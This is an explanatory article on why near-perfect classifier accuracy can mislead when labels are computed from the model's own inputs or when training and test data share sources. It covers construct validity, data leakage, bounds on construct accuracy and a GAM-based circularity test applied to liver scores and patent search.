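# What high accuracy shows when a classifier's labels are computed from its own inputs

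## What does it mean to compute labels from the inputs, or to share sources between training and test data?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns cases to categories, for example a blood sample to "ill" or "healthy", or a message to "malicious" or "harmless". In supervised classification, developers collect examples, each with input features (the measurements, pixels or words that describe the case) and a label (the category treated as correct). A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. A model can match its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold back part of the data as a test set and score the model only on that. In cross-validation, a common variant, they divide the data into perhaps five or ten parts, use each part once as the test set, and average the scores.

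A score near 100% on held-out data usually suggests that a model will do well on new cases, but two faults can make that inference unreliable. First, the developer may have computed the labels in both the training and test sets by applying a fixed rule to features the model also receives. Second, the training and test examples may come from the same patients, hospitals or datasets, so the test cases are hardly new.

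The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test cases on which the model's output agrees with the label. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one category is rare. If 50 of 1,000 samples carry the label "ill", a program that always answers "healthy" reaches 95%. Other measures account for this. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that have a positive label) and recall (the share of positive labels that the model finds). The kappa coefficient is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so chance-level agreement scores 0. The program that always answers "healthy" gets an AUC of 0.5, an F1 of 0 and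 a kappa of 0. But all of these measures compare the model's output with the label, so when a label is wrong, repeating the error raises the model's score on every one of them.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a laboratory wants a classifier that recognises a liver disease from routine blood tests. It has stored samples from 10,000 patients but no time to examine the patients themselves, so it labels a sample "ill" if one substance exceeds 1.2 units and "healthy" otherwise. It then trains the classifier on twenty measurements per sample, including that substance. The disease is the construct, the phenomenon that the classifier is meant to detect. The labelling rule is "ill if above 1.2", and its output is a computed label. The substance is a defining feature because the rule uses it.

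The learning algorithm needs only one of the twenty columns. A decision tree, a model built from yes-or-no questions about single features, can split that column anywhere between the highest "healthy" value and the lowest "ill" value in the training data. If those values are 1.19 and 1.21, the tree can get wrong only the few test samples that fall between them. Its benchmark accuracy, meaning its agreement with the labels, will be close to 100% whatever the other nineteen columns contain and however weakly the substance is related to the disease. The model succeeds by recovering the labelling rule, which is called circularity. If doctors later examined 1,000 of the patients and found the label right for 800, the label validity would be 80%. A classifier that reproduces every label would then have a construct accuracy of 80% and a test score of 100%.

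Rules like this are common in medicine. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) explains that the liver part of SOFA, a score for organ failure in intensive care, rises from 0 to 1 when bilirubin in the blood passes 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, and that the current consensus definition of sepsis builds on SOFA. *Healthsheet* (2022), a questionnaire for documenting health datasets, has separate entries for gold-standard labels, such as cancers confirmed by biopsy, and for proxy labels computed from available data, the latter with a follow-up question about which features were used. The choice of rule matters because experts revise their definitions. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) gives the example of acute kidney injury, which has two recent definitions, and concludes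 that good performance on such labels is only as good as the criteria behind them.

The other fault is in how developers divide the data. Suppose an archive holds 2,000 scans, ten from each of 200 patients, and each scan is labeled with its patient's diagnosis. A developer randomly assigns 1,600 scans to the training set and 400 to the test set. The chance that a given test scan's nine companions all land in the test set too is below one in a million, so almost every test scan has a companion from the same patient in the training set. A model can therefore score well by matching each test scan to the most similar training scan, using features such as the ribs or an implant, and returning that scan's diagnosis. This method doesn't work for new patients. The division is a shared-source split because it puts examples from the same source, here a patient, in both sets. Keeping all of each patient's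 scans in one set removes the problem at the level of patients, though all the patients may still come from one hospital.

Even loosely related cases can inflate a score when they are split between training and test data. In *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023) predicted three psychometric scores from brain connectivity in the Human Connectome Project, whose volunteers include twins and other siblings. They ran ten-fold cross-validation twice, once allowing families to be split and once keeping each family together. The correlation between predicted and true scores was lower overall when families stayed together. Repeated scans of one person are much more alike than scans of siblings.

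### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the gap between a measurement and what it stands for long before machine learning researchers did. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what investigators should establish about a test before publishing it. The committee's chief innovation was the term construct validity, and two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), then explained the reasoning at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They use "construct" to mean an attribute that people supposedly have and that test performance supposedly reflects, such as proneness to anxiety. Other kinds of validation rely on something the investigator already accepts, either a criterion, such as a later outcome or a psychiatrist's diagnosis, or a defined body of material from which the test items are sampled. Investigators need construct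 validation when they accept no such standard as fully adequate.

Their example of hunger is much like the blood test. An experimenter can define hunger as the time since an animal last fed. A theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues will reject that definition because it ignores, among other things, how much energy the animal has spent. Time since feeding corresponds roughly to the 1.2 cut-off, and hunger to the disease.

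When there is no perfect criterion for a construct, Cronbach and Meehl judge whether a measurement captures it by the whole pattern of evidence, which can support the claim to varying degrees. In their hypothetical example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. That fits a test of anxiety and a test of academic ambition equally well, so the investigator looks for evidence on which the two readings differ. The test also correlates .45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims, which counts against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that a correlation can be too high. Test makers first choose items for children's intelligence tests partly because success on them rises with age, but an item that correlated .95 with age among elementary school pupils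 would be suspect, since age is only a rough marker of intelligence. A near-perfect match with a rough computed label is suspect for the same reason.

A fixed rule is not inherently inferior to human judgement. People first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold. They then came to rely on it instead of that sense because different observers got the same readings, and the readings were consistently related to other facts, such as melting points. This was evidence from outside the rule, which the laboratory's cut-off in the invented example still lacks.

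Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to machine learning. They call the step from a construct to something measurable its operationalization, and they argue that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its operationalization. They divide construct validity into seven aspects: whether the measurements look plausible, cover the construct fully, agree with other validated measures of it, accidentally pick up other constructs, predict related facts, and support known hypotheses, and what consequences follow from using them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine language models that serve as judges.

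Two of the seven bear directly on test scores. Jacobs and Wallach stress that the first, predictive validity, differs from prediction on held-out data. It requires the measurements to predict relevant facts that did not go into the operationalization. For the blood test, that might be whether patients later needed treatment. The second, agreement with another measure, is weak evidence if nobody has validated that measure. Two scores for the risk of reoffending that both use arrests to stand for crimes will tend to agree, and both will leave out crimes that lead to no arrest.

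In their health care example, some American health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting future costs, assuming that cost reflects need. But cost also reflects access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that Black and white patients with comparable future costs did not have comparable health, and that only 18% of the patients one such model identified were Black. A model could predict costs perfectly on held-out patients and still have this fault.

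### Where the two faults sit among kinds of leakage

Machine-learning researchers usually discuss such problems under the name of data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from the way researchers collect, sample or pre-process their data. The relationship is absent from the population about which the researchers make their claim, so the score usually comes out too high. Their taxonomy sorts eight types of leakage into three main categories:

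- The training and test sets lack a clean separation, for instance because there is no test set, because duplicates sit in both, or because researchers selected features or filled in missing values on all the data at once.
- The model uses features that are not legitimate, such as a proxy for the outcome.
- The test set does not come from the distribution of scientific interest. This covers test data older than the training data, dependence between training and test samples, and a biased choice of test cases.

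Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers that document errors in 17 fields, all of which reported leakage. The errors affected 294 papers in total. They treat this figure as a lower bound because they could not search systematically, since each field has its own words for the problem, and because most of the reviews looked at the text of papers without checking code or data. The count does not measure the share of all machine-learning papers that are affected. In May 2024, a later tally on Princeton University's project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, stood at 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

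Kapoor and Narayanan also repeated the analyses for one subject, civil war prediction. Of the twelve papers that shared complete code and data, four contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After the errors were corrected, a complex model still outperformed logistic regression in only one case, where its lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

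In this scheme, a shared-source split clearly falls under dependence between training and test samples. One of their examples is a histopathology study with different observations of the same patient in both the training and test sets. They add that dependence does no harm if the claim itself concerns cases with the same dependence. For example, a model that will only ever read new scans of the 200 patients in the archive can fairly be tested on those patients.

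Computed labels fit less neatly into the survey's eight types of leakage. The nearest type is illegitimate features, illustrated by a study that used anti-hypertensive drugs as a feature for predicting hypertension. The blood value, however, is an ordinary measurement that any doctor may consult. The survey puts the other half of the problem, an outcome variable that is a poor proxy for the phenomenon, under "data quality", outside the types of leakage. Sasse and colleagues do have a category for the first half, building the target from one or more of the features, which they call feature-to-target leakage. For instance, someone might cluster the data and then train a classifier to predict the clusters. The classifier then only has to reverse-engineer the clustering. Hagmann and colleagues prefer to treat the problem as separate from leakage.

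The dispute over names matters mainly because it hides a practical difference. Deleting the blood value from the inputs removes the direct circularity and will probably lower the test score, but it doesn't change the labels, which are still right for 80% of patients in the invented case.

### Defining features, illegitimate features, shortcuts and label error

A defining feature predicts the label because someone wrote it into the labelling rule. Hagmann and colleagues stress that the feature itself is unobjectionable, since doctors may properly diagnose by a consensus definition and the measurements in it are proper inputs. The problem is using those measurements both as inputs and to compute the label. If a second hospital applies the same 1.2 cut-off to its own samples, the model will match those labels almost perfectly too, so a trial on outside data can miss this fault even though it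 catches many others. Detecting it takes a different kind of test, such as comparing models fitted with and without the suspect feature.

An illegitimate feature carries information that the model should not have, typically because nobody will have it when the model is in use. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* gives the extreme example of a model that predicts whether hospital patients die from all data up to the moment of death. It would score very well but have no clinical use. Sasse and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which radiologists who label images also record the size and position of each abnormality, and a developer feeds those notes to the model even though the model is meant to spare radiologists that work. A feature can be both defining and illegitimate, as in the liver example if doctors need an answer before the result for the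 decisive substance is back.

A shortcut predicts the label in the benchmark without being part of the construct. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on test images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the label. It could have passed the first test by using at least three rules: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on data drawn in the same way as the training data cannot distinguish such rules. A shortcut thus comes from an accident in how people gathered the data, and it fails on data without that accident.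 In a shared-source split, the patient's identity is a shortcut that still works on the test set, because the same patients appear in both sets.

Random label error instead lowers the score. If a clerk mistypes 3% of the labels at random, a classifier that detects the disease perfectly will score about 97%, because no input predicts which labels are wrong. A labelling rule makes systematic errors, which a model can learn if it has the defining features. Jacobs and Wallach draw a similar distinction for measurements of height. Averaging many readings cancels out the errors of an unbiased ruler, but it doesn't correct the heights on dating websites, which are too large, and more so for men than for women.

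When labels are computed from the inputs, a model can predict even random errors in the labels. Suppose the laboratory's analyser misreads a true value of 1.1 as 1.3. The rule then labels a healthy patient "ill", and the model, which receives the same 1.3, predicts "ill" too. If the model had received a second, independent reading of the sample, some of these errors would have made its predictions differ from the labels near the cut-off, and the test score would have been lower.

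## What does a high accuracy figure establish by itself?

Benchmark accuracy and label validity together usually fix only a range for construct accuracy.

### The bounds on construct accuracy

Take a task with two categories. Write a for benchmark accuracy, q for label validity and c for construct accuracy, all for the same set of cases. The model is right about the construct when it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one. Let x be the share of cases in which the label is correct and the model agrees with it. The totals then determine the other three cells:

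| | Label correct | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with label | x (model right) | a − x (model wrong) | a |
| Model disagrees with label | q − x (model wrong) | 1 − a − q + x (model right) | 1 − a |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

Adding the two cells in which the model is right gives c = 1 − a − q + 2x. The benchmark doesn't reveal x. But no cell can be negative, so x cannot exceed a or q, and it cannot fall below 0 or a + q − 1. Putting these limits into the formula gives

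|a + q − 1| ≤ c ≤ 1 − |a − q|.

In the liver example, the labels are right for 80% of patients, so 200 of 1,000 test patients have a wrong label. If a classifier scores 0.99, its predictions differ from the labels for 10 patients. If all 10 have wrong labels, the classifier is right for 810 patients. If all 10 have correct labels, it is right for 790. Its construct accuracy is therefore between 0.79 and 0.81. A classifier that scores 0.90 differs from the labels for 100 patients, so its construct accuracy can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, and it may be the better model despite its lower score.

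A score above q also implies that the model shares some of the labels' errors. To agree with 990 labels when only 800 are correct, the model must repeat at least 190 of the 200 wrong ones. If its errors were unrelated to the labels' errors, it could not score above 0.80. For example, a model with a construct accuracy of 0.95 would score 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77.

Medical researchers meet the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference test. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls the result "apparent" performance and derives the tightest possible bounds on true performance without assuming that the two tests err independently. The paper applies this method to BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. In the study behind its American emergency authorisation, BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of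 the people who tested positive by PCR. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false alarm, the antigen test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%. The upper figure applies if the antigen test also missed everyone PCR missed (0.9 × 15.4% + 10%).

Two tests can plausibly miss the same cases when both rely on the same kind of sample, such as a nasal swab. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) splits the distortion in measured accuracy into one term for the reference's imperfection and another for the dependence between the tests. When the tests' errors tend to coincide, the dependence term raises apparent performance and can outweigh the other term. This dependence is extreme when a classifier receives the same number that a rule used to compute the label.

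The table implies that construct accuracy (c) can differ from label validity (q) by at most 1 − a, so c approaches q as a approaches 1. A score of 0.999 places construct accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of label validity, which the benchmark did not measure. That score is equally compatible with labels that are right 80% or 98% of the time. Evidence about label validity has to come from elsewhere, such as from doctors who examine a sample of the patients or, for sepsis, from how often experts agree with labels computed from the consensus definition.

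More test data labelled by the same rule does not narrow the range for construct accuracy. With 1,000 test cases, a score of 0.99 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. With a million cases, the margin shrinks to about 0.02 percentage points, so the developer knows *a* almost exactly. But the same cut-off produced every additional label, so one label in five is still wrong and construct accuracy is still between 0.79 and 0.81.

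### How a perfect detector can lose to a copy of the rule

A classifier that detected the liver disease perfectly would disagree with all 200 wrong labels and score 0.80, while a copy of the 1.2 cut-off would score 1.00. On a leaderboard ranked by test score, any model that matched 85% of the labels would also place above the perfect detector.

In a two-category task, a model's lead over a rival guarantees that it has higher construct accuracy only if the lead exceeds twice the share of wrong labels, 2(1 − q). Each wrong label that the model copies and its rival corrects adds to the model's score but subtracts from its construct accuracy, relative to the rival's. If 80% of labels are correct (q = 0.80), the lead must exceed 40 percentage points. A model with a smaller lead may still be better, but the scores alone cannot establish that. Obradović makes a related complaint about American regulatory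 guidance on diagnostic tests, under which a study cannot show that a new test outperforms its reference.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports that correcting labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reversed some models' rankings on the corrected images. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels in the 50,000 validation images, and crowd workers checked them. For 1,428 images, most of the workers agreed on a different label. The study then compared 34 existing models on these images alone. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first.

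Part of this reversal is automatic, because an answer that matches a wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. ResNet-50 also supplied the predictions behind the suggested corrections, which may have favoured ResNet-18. On the whole validation set, where correctable images made up only 2.9% of the cases counted, the ranking hardly changed. When the researchers left out correctly labelled images to simulate test sets with a higher proportion of errors, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once correctable images made up about 9% of the set.

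Later relabelling by people suggests that ImageNet has more errors than the crowd workers confirmed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) puts the share of wrong validation labels at 11.1%, and at 61% among images where all 66 classifiers in one comparison disagreed with the label. Wrong labels don't always change how models rank, though. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed to classify, and 32% of those it took from ImageNet have no correct label. When Guo rescored models on these images against corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. This is probably because few of the models reproduced the wrong labels, so the errors affected all their scores by about the same amount. Wrong labels could change the ranking more when models can infer the labelling rule from their inputs, since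 some may reproduce the rule's errors far more completely than others.

The choice of input features can produce the same reversal. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) simulated people whose arrests depend on both their behaviour and how heavily police patrol their neighbourhood. One model predicted future arrests from past arrests, and another also used the neighbourhood. The larger model always predicted arrests better, but it predicted future behaviour worse when neighbourhood had little influence on behaviour. In that case, of two people with the same arrest record, the one in the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again.

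Their general theorem says that a feature harms a linear model if, with the other features held fixed, its correlations with the proxy label and the true outcome have opposite signs. They also examined the health-cost problem described earlier, using synthetic data built to resemble real patient records. At every programme size they tried, a model with 150 predictors of future cost identified fewer patients with complex needs than a model with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details.

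### When a model can outperform its labels

A model need not inherit the flaws of its training labels if the errors look random given the inputs. Suppose that 90% of patients with a certain combination of blood values are ill, and that a clerk flips 20% of all labels at random. Then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of these patients carry the label "ill". A model that learns the more common label answers "ill" and is right for 90% of them, although the labels are right for only 80%. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the argument to flip rates that vary between inputs. The best classifier stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip at any given input.

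If the rule instead labels all these patients "healthy" because the decisive substance is at 1.1, the more common label is wrong for 90% of them, and additional training examples only reinforce it.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, express this difference as a ratio. For two categories, the ratio at a given input is the probability of the positive label minus one half, divided by the probability that the true category is positive minus one half. Negative values count as zero. The clerk's labels give (0.74 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6, so they still indicate the true category, but less strongly. The cut-off gives zero. If the ratio may be zero for a share ε of cases, then in the worst case any learning method's error stays at least ε/2 above the best achievable, however many examples it receives. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent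 Label Noise*, likewise conclude that noisy examples are not enough without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

Large models provide the best-known evidence for the objection. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model learns only from a weaker model's labels, yet outperforms it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the original result, in which a language model at the level of GPT-4, trained on labels from one at the level of the much older GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Earlier explanations assume that the stronger model has greater capacity, that its training penalises complicated fits more, or that its training stops before it has learned all the weaker model's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theoretical framework that establishes the effect when the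 stronger model cannot fit the weaker model's mistakes. A cut-off on a single column, by contrast, is about the easiest pattern for a model to fit.

A student that outperforms its labels must also disagree with them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) restates the result that, apart from a residual term, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the "misfit" between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. This bound does not guarantee any gain when the misfit is zero. For classification, the two-by-two table shows that the gain, c − q, cannot exceed 1 − a, so a model that matches 99% of its test labels can be at most one percentage point more accurate than they are. The objection therefore has little force against near-perfect scores.

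For intermediate scores, the student's performance depends on which of the teachers' errors it can represent. Li and Cai (2026) prove this for linear learners and squared error in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 3 in the world where most of the teachers' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 in the world where most of it lies inside. They also construct a pair of worlds with identical unlabelled data and teacher outputs, in which a student learning from the same teacher does better than that teacher in one world and worse in the other. Distinguishing such worlds requires correctly labelled cases.

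Developers also tend to keep whichever version of a model scores best, which can reward copying the labelling rule. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied weak supervision, in which heuristics such as keyword rules label the training texts. It compared five training methods on eight English-language datasets with correctly labelled test sets. All five methods beat the rule-made labels when the researchers used a correctly labelled validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When the same rules had labelled the validation set, the methods barely beat those labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

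A few correct labels made a large difference. In most of the classification tasks, the benefit of using correct examples to choose a model levelled off at around 30 per class. With more than ten per class, training directly on those examples usually worked better than any of the weak-supervision methods. The study also found that pretrained language models tend towards broader linguistic patterns rather than the shallow rules behind the labels, so a model may not copy a rule even when the rule is recoverable. But a developer who chooses models by how well they agree with the rules works against that tendency.

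### What the source alone can predict

When every label is right (q = 1), the bounds give c = a, so the model's construct accuracy on the test set equals its score. Shared sources can still make that score higher than the model's accuracy on patients from elsewhere.

Consider a predictor that sees only which source a case comes from. Let P(s) be the share of cases from source s, and π_s the share of positives within it. The predictor's best answer for every case in a source is that source's more common category, which is right for a share max(π_s, 1 − π_s) of them. Its overall accuracy is therefore

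Σ P(s) · max(π_s, 1 − π_s),

where the sum runs over all sources. If each source is one patient and all of a patient's scans carry the same diagnosis, every π_s is 0 or 1 and the formula gives 100%. This is what makes the split archive of scans in the earlier example so easy to classify.

The effect is also large when sources merely differ in how common the disease is. Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 patients each, and the predictor answers "ill" for everyone at hospital A and "healthy" for everyone at hospital B:

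| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The pooled AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the predictor ranks them correctly. With probability 0.18, they come from the same hospital and tie, so the pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within either hospital, every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.50. At a new hospital where half the patients are ill, the predictor has no useful information and its accuracy falls to 50%.

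Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, with chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Because both rates are below half, a predictor that uses only the hospital is most accurate when it answers "no pneumonia" for every image. This gives about 90% accuracy, the same as ignoring the hospital. The hospital's predictive value does show up in the AUC, which was 0.861 when images were ranked only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, without using any pixels.

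A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled AUC can exceed both because it is computed over pairs of positive and negative images, and at the hospitals' pneumonia rates, roughly 73% of those pairs have the positive image from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can rank these pairs correctly without recognising pneumonia. On images from a third source, in Indiana, the AUC was 0.815.

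The same researchers then varied the difference in prevalence between the two hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had 5% positives, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% positives at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The Indiana estimates are imprecise because only 39 images there were positive, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much too large to be due to chance. With prevalence this different between the hospitals, predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76.

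Reporting AUC separately for each hospital removes the part of the score that comes from differences in prevalence between hospitals. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which describes a system that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory cultures are ready, does this for four hospitals. The median AUC was 0.765 over 28 combinations of antibiotic and hospital, and adding the patient's hospital as an input changed the median by less than 0.001. All four hospitals had contributed training data, and the paper states that the figures do not measure transfer to a hospital absent from training. A within-hospital score can still depend partly on local habits of testing and recording, and this dependence would only become apparent at a hospital with different habits.

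## How can one tell that a model has only recovered the labelling rule?

A team that trains a model on someone else's benchmark may not know that a fixed rule produced the labels, or which features the rule used. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, designed a statistical test for this situation. It searches for a small set of features that reproduces the labels almost perfectly and makes all other features redundant. An auditor can apply the test to a dataset, or to a model's predictions without access to its parameters or training data.

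### The circularity test

The test uses generalised additive models (GAMs), which predict a label by adding up a separate contribution from each feature:

g(E[Y | x]) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[Y | x] is the expected label Y for a case with features x₁ to xₚ. The function g adapts the formula to the type of label, and for numerical labels it can leave E[Y | x] unchanged. Each f is a curve, called a feature shape, learned from the data. These curves can bend, unlike the straight lines of ordinary linear regression, and an auditor can plot them to see what each feature contributes. In a GAM fitted to the labels of the invented liver example, the shape for the decisive substance would be flat up to 1.2 units, rise steeply there, and then stay flat.

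Hagmann and Riezler measure how well a GAM fits by its explained deviance, D². For numerical labels with normally distributed errors,

D² = 1 − Σ(y − μ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a case's label, μ the GAM's prediction for it and ȳ the average label. D² is 1 if the GAM reproduces every label and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average every time. For other types of label, a measure based on likelihood replaces the squared error. D² is not an accuracy: a value of 26% means that the GAM's squared error is 26% smaller than that of a constant prediction.

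The test also checks for nullification, where a feature's fitted curve becomes a flat line at zero once the defining features are in the model. Suppose an enzyme tends to rise with the decisive substance. In a GAM without the substance, the enzyme helps to predict the label. Once the GAM includes the substance, the enzyme adds nothing, because the label depends on the substance alone. Hagmann and Riezler derive this from a general property of the fitting method. With enough data, the fitted curves converge on the function that produced the labels, and that function doesn't include features outside the rule. The derivation assumes that a GAM can represent the rule and that only one set of curves does so.

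The test has two steps:

1. Fit a GAM to every combination of candidate features and pick the combination with the highest D², which must be close to 1. If several tie, pick the one whose GAM is least complex.
2. Add the remaining features and check that all their shapes are flat.

Ranking features by their correlation with the label would not be enough, because features outside the labelling rule can correlate with the label about as strongly as features in the rule. Nullification helps to distinguish them, because a feature that is only a good predictor normally leaves the other features some influence.

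### Liver scores

Hagmann and Riezler tried the test on records of 620 patients from a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany. The labels were liver SOFA scores, which depend only on bilirubin:

| Bilirubin (mg/dl) | Liver SOFA score |
|---|---|
| up to 1.2 | 0 |
| above 1.2, up to 1.9 | 1 |
| above 1.9, up to 5.9 | 2 |
| above 5.9, up to 11.9 | 3 |
| above 11.9 | 4 |

The candidate inputs were bilirubin and four other measurements that correlate with the score: two liver enzymes, a measure of blood clotting, and cardiac output. Every GAM that included bilirubin reached a D² of 100%, and the simplest used bilirubin alone. Its fitted curve was a step function with jumps at the official cut-offs. Without bilirubin, the other four measurements reached a D² of 26% and each had some influence on the prediction, but their fitted curves became flat when bilirubin was added.

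This result shows that a model could recover the rule from the data, but not that any particular model has done so. To examine a particular model, the auditor runs it on test cases and fits a GAM, called a student model, to its predictions instead of to the labels. The auditor then applies the two steps of the test to the student.

The black box in this experiment was a seven-layer neural network with all 45 available measurements as inputs. It was trained on 323,404 measurement points and matched 98.1% of the labels on another 80,671. Hagmann and Riezler chose the five measurements that correlated most strongly with its predictions. A student model given all five, including bilirubin, reproduced those predictions with a D² of 99%, and its shapes for the other four were flat. A student without bilirubin reached 70%. The network's predictions therefore followed bilirubin almost exclusively.

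In the later version of this work, Hagmann and colleagues added a control by training one network with bilirubin, which scored 97% on the test data, and another without it, which scored 76%. For the first network, the student's D² was 99% with bilirubin and 40% without it. For the second, it was 39% with bilirubin and 34% without it, and no feature nullified the others. So the test did not flag bilirubin just because it was a candidate.

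They also tested the first network with every patient's bilirubin value replaced by the average. It then gave a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the share of zeros among the test labels. The network trained without bilirubin was thus no more accurate than a program that always answers 0. But that network's predictions did vary with the other measurements, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what it learned.

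### Patent search and partial circularity

The patent experiment shows more clearly how much a model can fail to learn when its inputs include the features that define the labels. Patent applicants must cite the earlier patents that bear on their claim to originality, and search programs help find them. Few datasets contain expert judgements of relevance, so researchers commonly compute relevance labels from citations. An earlier patent scores 3 if it belongs to the same family (the same invention patented in another country), 2 if a patent examiner cited it, 1 if the applicant cited it, and 0 otherwise.

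Hagmann and Riezler used 425,065 pairs of a Japanese query patent and an English document. Each pair had two measures of textual similarity, one based on shared words and the other from a neural network. It also had three yes-or-no features, one for each kind of citation link. The GAM with only the citation features reached a D² of 100%, and adding the similarity measures changed nothing. The similarity measures alone reached 62%.

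For the black-box experiment, they simplified the labels to "relevant" for any of the three links and "irrelevant" for none. They trained neural networks on 1,500 queries and tested them on another 500:

| Features available to the network | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| Similarity measures and all three citation features | 100% |
| The same network, with citation features set to zero at test time | 0% |
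| Similarity measures only | 75.9% |
| Similarity measures and applicant citations | 83% |
| Similarity measures, applicant citations and examiner citations | nearly 100% |

An F1 of 0% means the network correctly identified no relevant documents. Yet the two similarity measures were still among its inputs, and the network trained on them alone reached 75.9%. The first network had evidently not learned to use them, because the citation features already determined every label.

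The last two rows of the table show partial circularity, in which the model receives some but not all of the defining features. With applicant citations only, both similarity measures still contributed strongly in the student model. When examiner citations were added, word similarity had less influence and the neural similarity score became irrelevant. Examiner citations are also illegitimate features if the program is meant to help examiners, because those citations don't exist yet when an examiner begins a search.

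Partial circularity may be harder to notice in practice. An F1 of 83% would not look suspicious, and the test's first step is inconclusive when no combination of features comes close to a D² of 1. Only the comparison with 75.9% shows that part of the labelling rule raised the score. Something similar happened in a 2010 patent-search competition, where one team added the applicant's own citations, taken from the query patent, to its search results. Other researchers later questioned the evaluation's validity because these citations overlapped with the examiners' citations.

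### Where the test gives unclear or misleading results

Fitting a GAM to every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Five candidates have 31 combinations, twenty have about a million, and the 45 measurements in the Mannheim data have about 35 trillion. Hagmann and Riezler therefore tested only a handful of features at a time, and the later paper's procedure does the same by starting with candidates that correlate strongly with the labels. This shortcut can miss a defining feature. For instance, an older definition of sepsis counts a body temperature above 38°C or below 36°C as a warning sign. Temperature could then help to define the label and still have a linear correlation with it near zero, because the effects of high and low temperatures cancel out.

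The later paper also changes how the test measures complexity. The 2021 version counts adjustable parameters, which overstates a GAM's real freedom because the fitting procedure smooths the curves. Hagmann and colleagues instead use effective degrees of freedom, a standard statistical measure that accounts for the smoothing.

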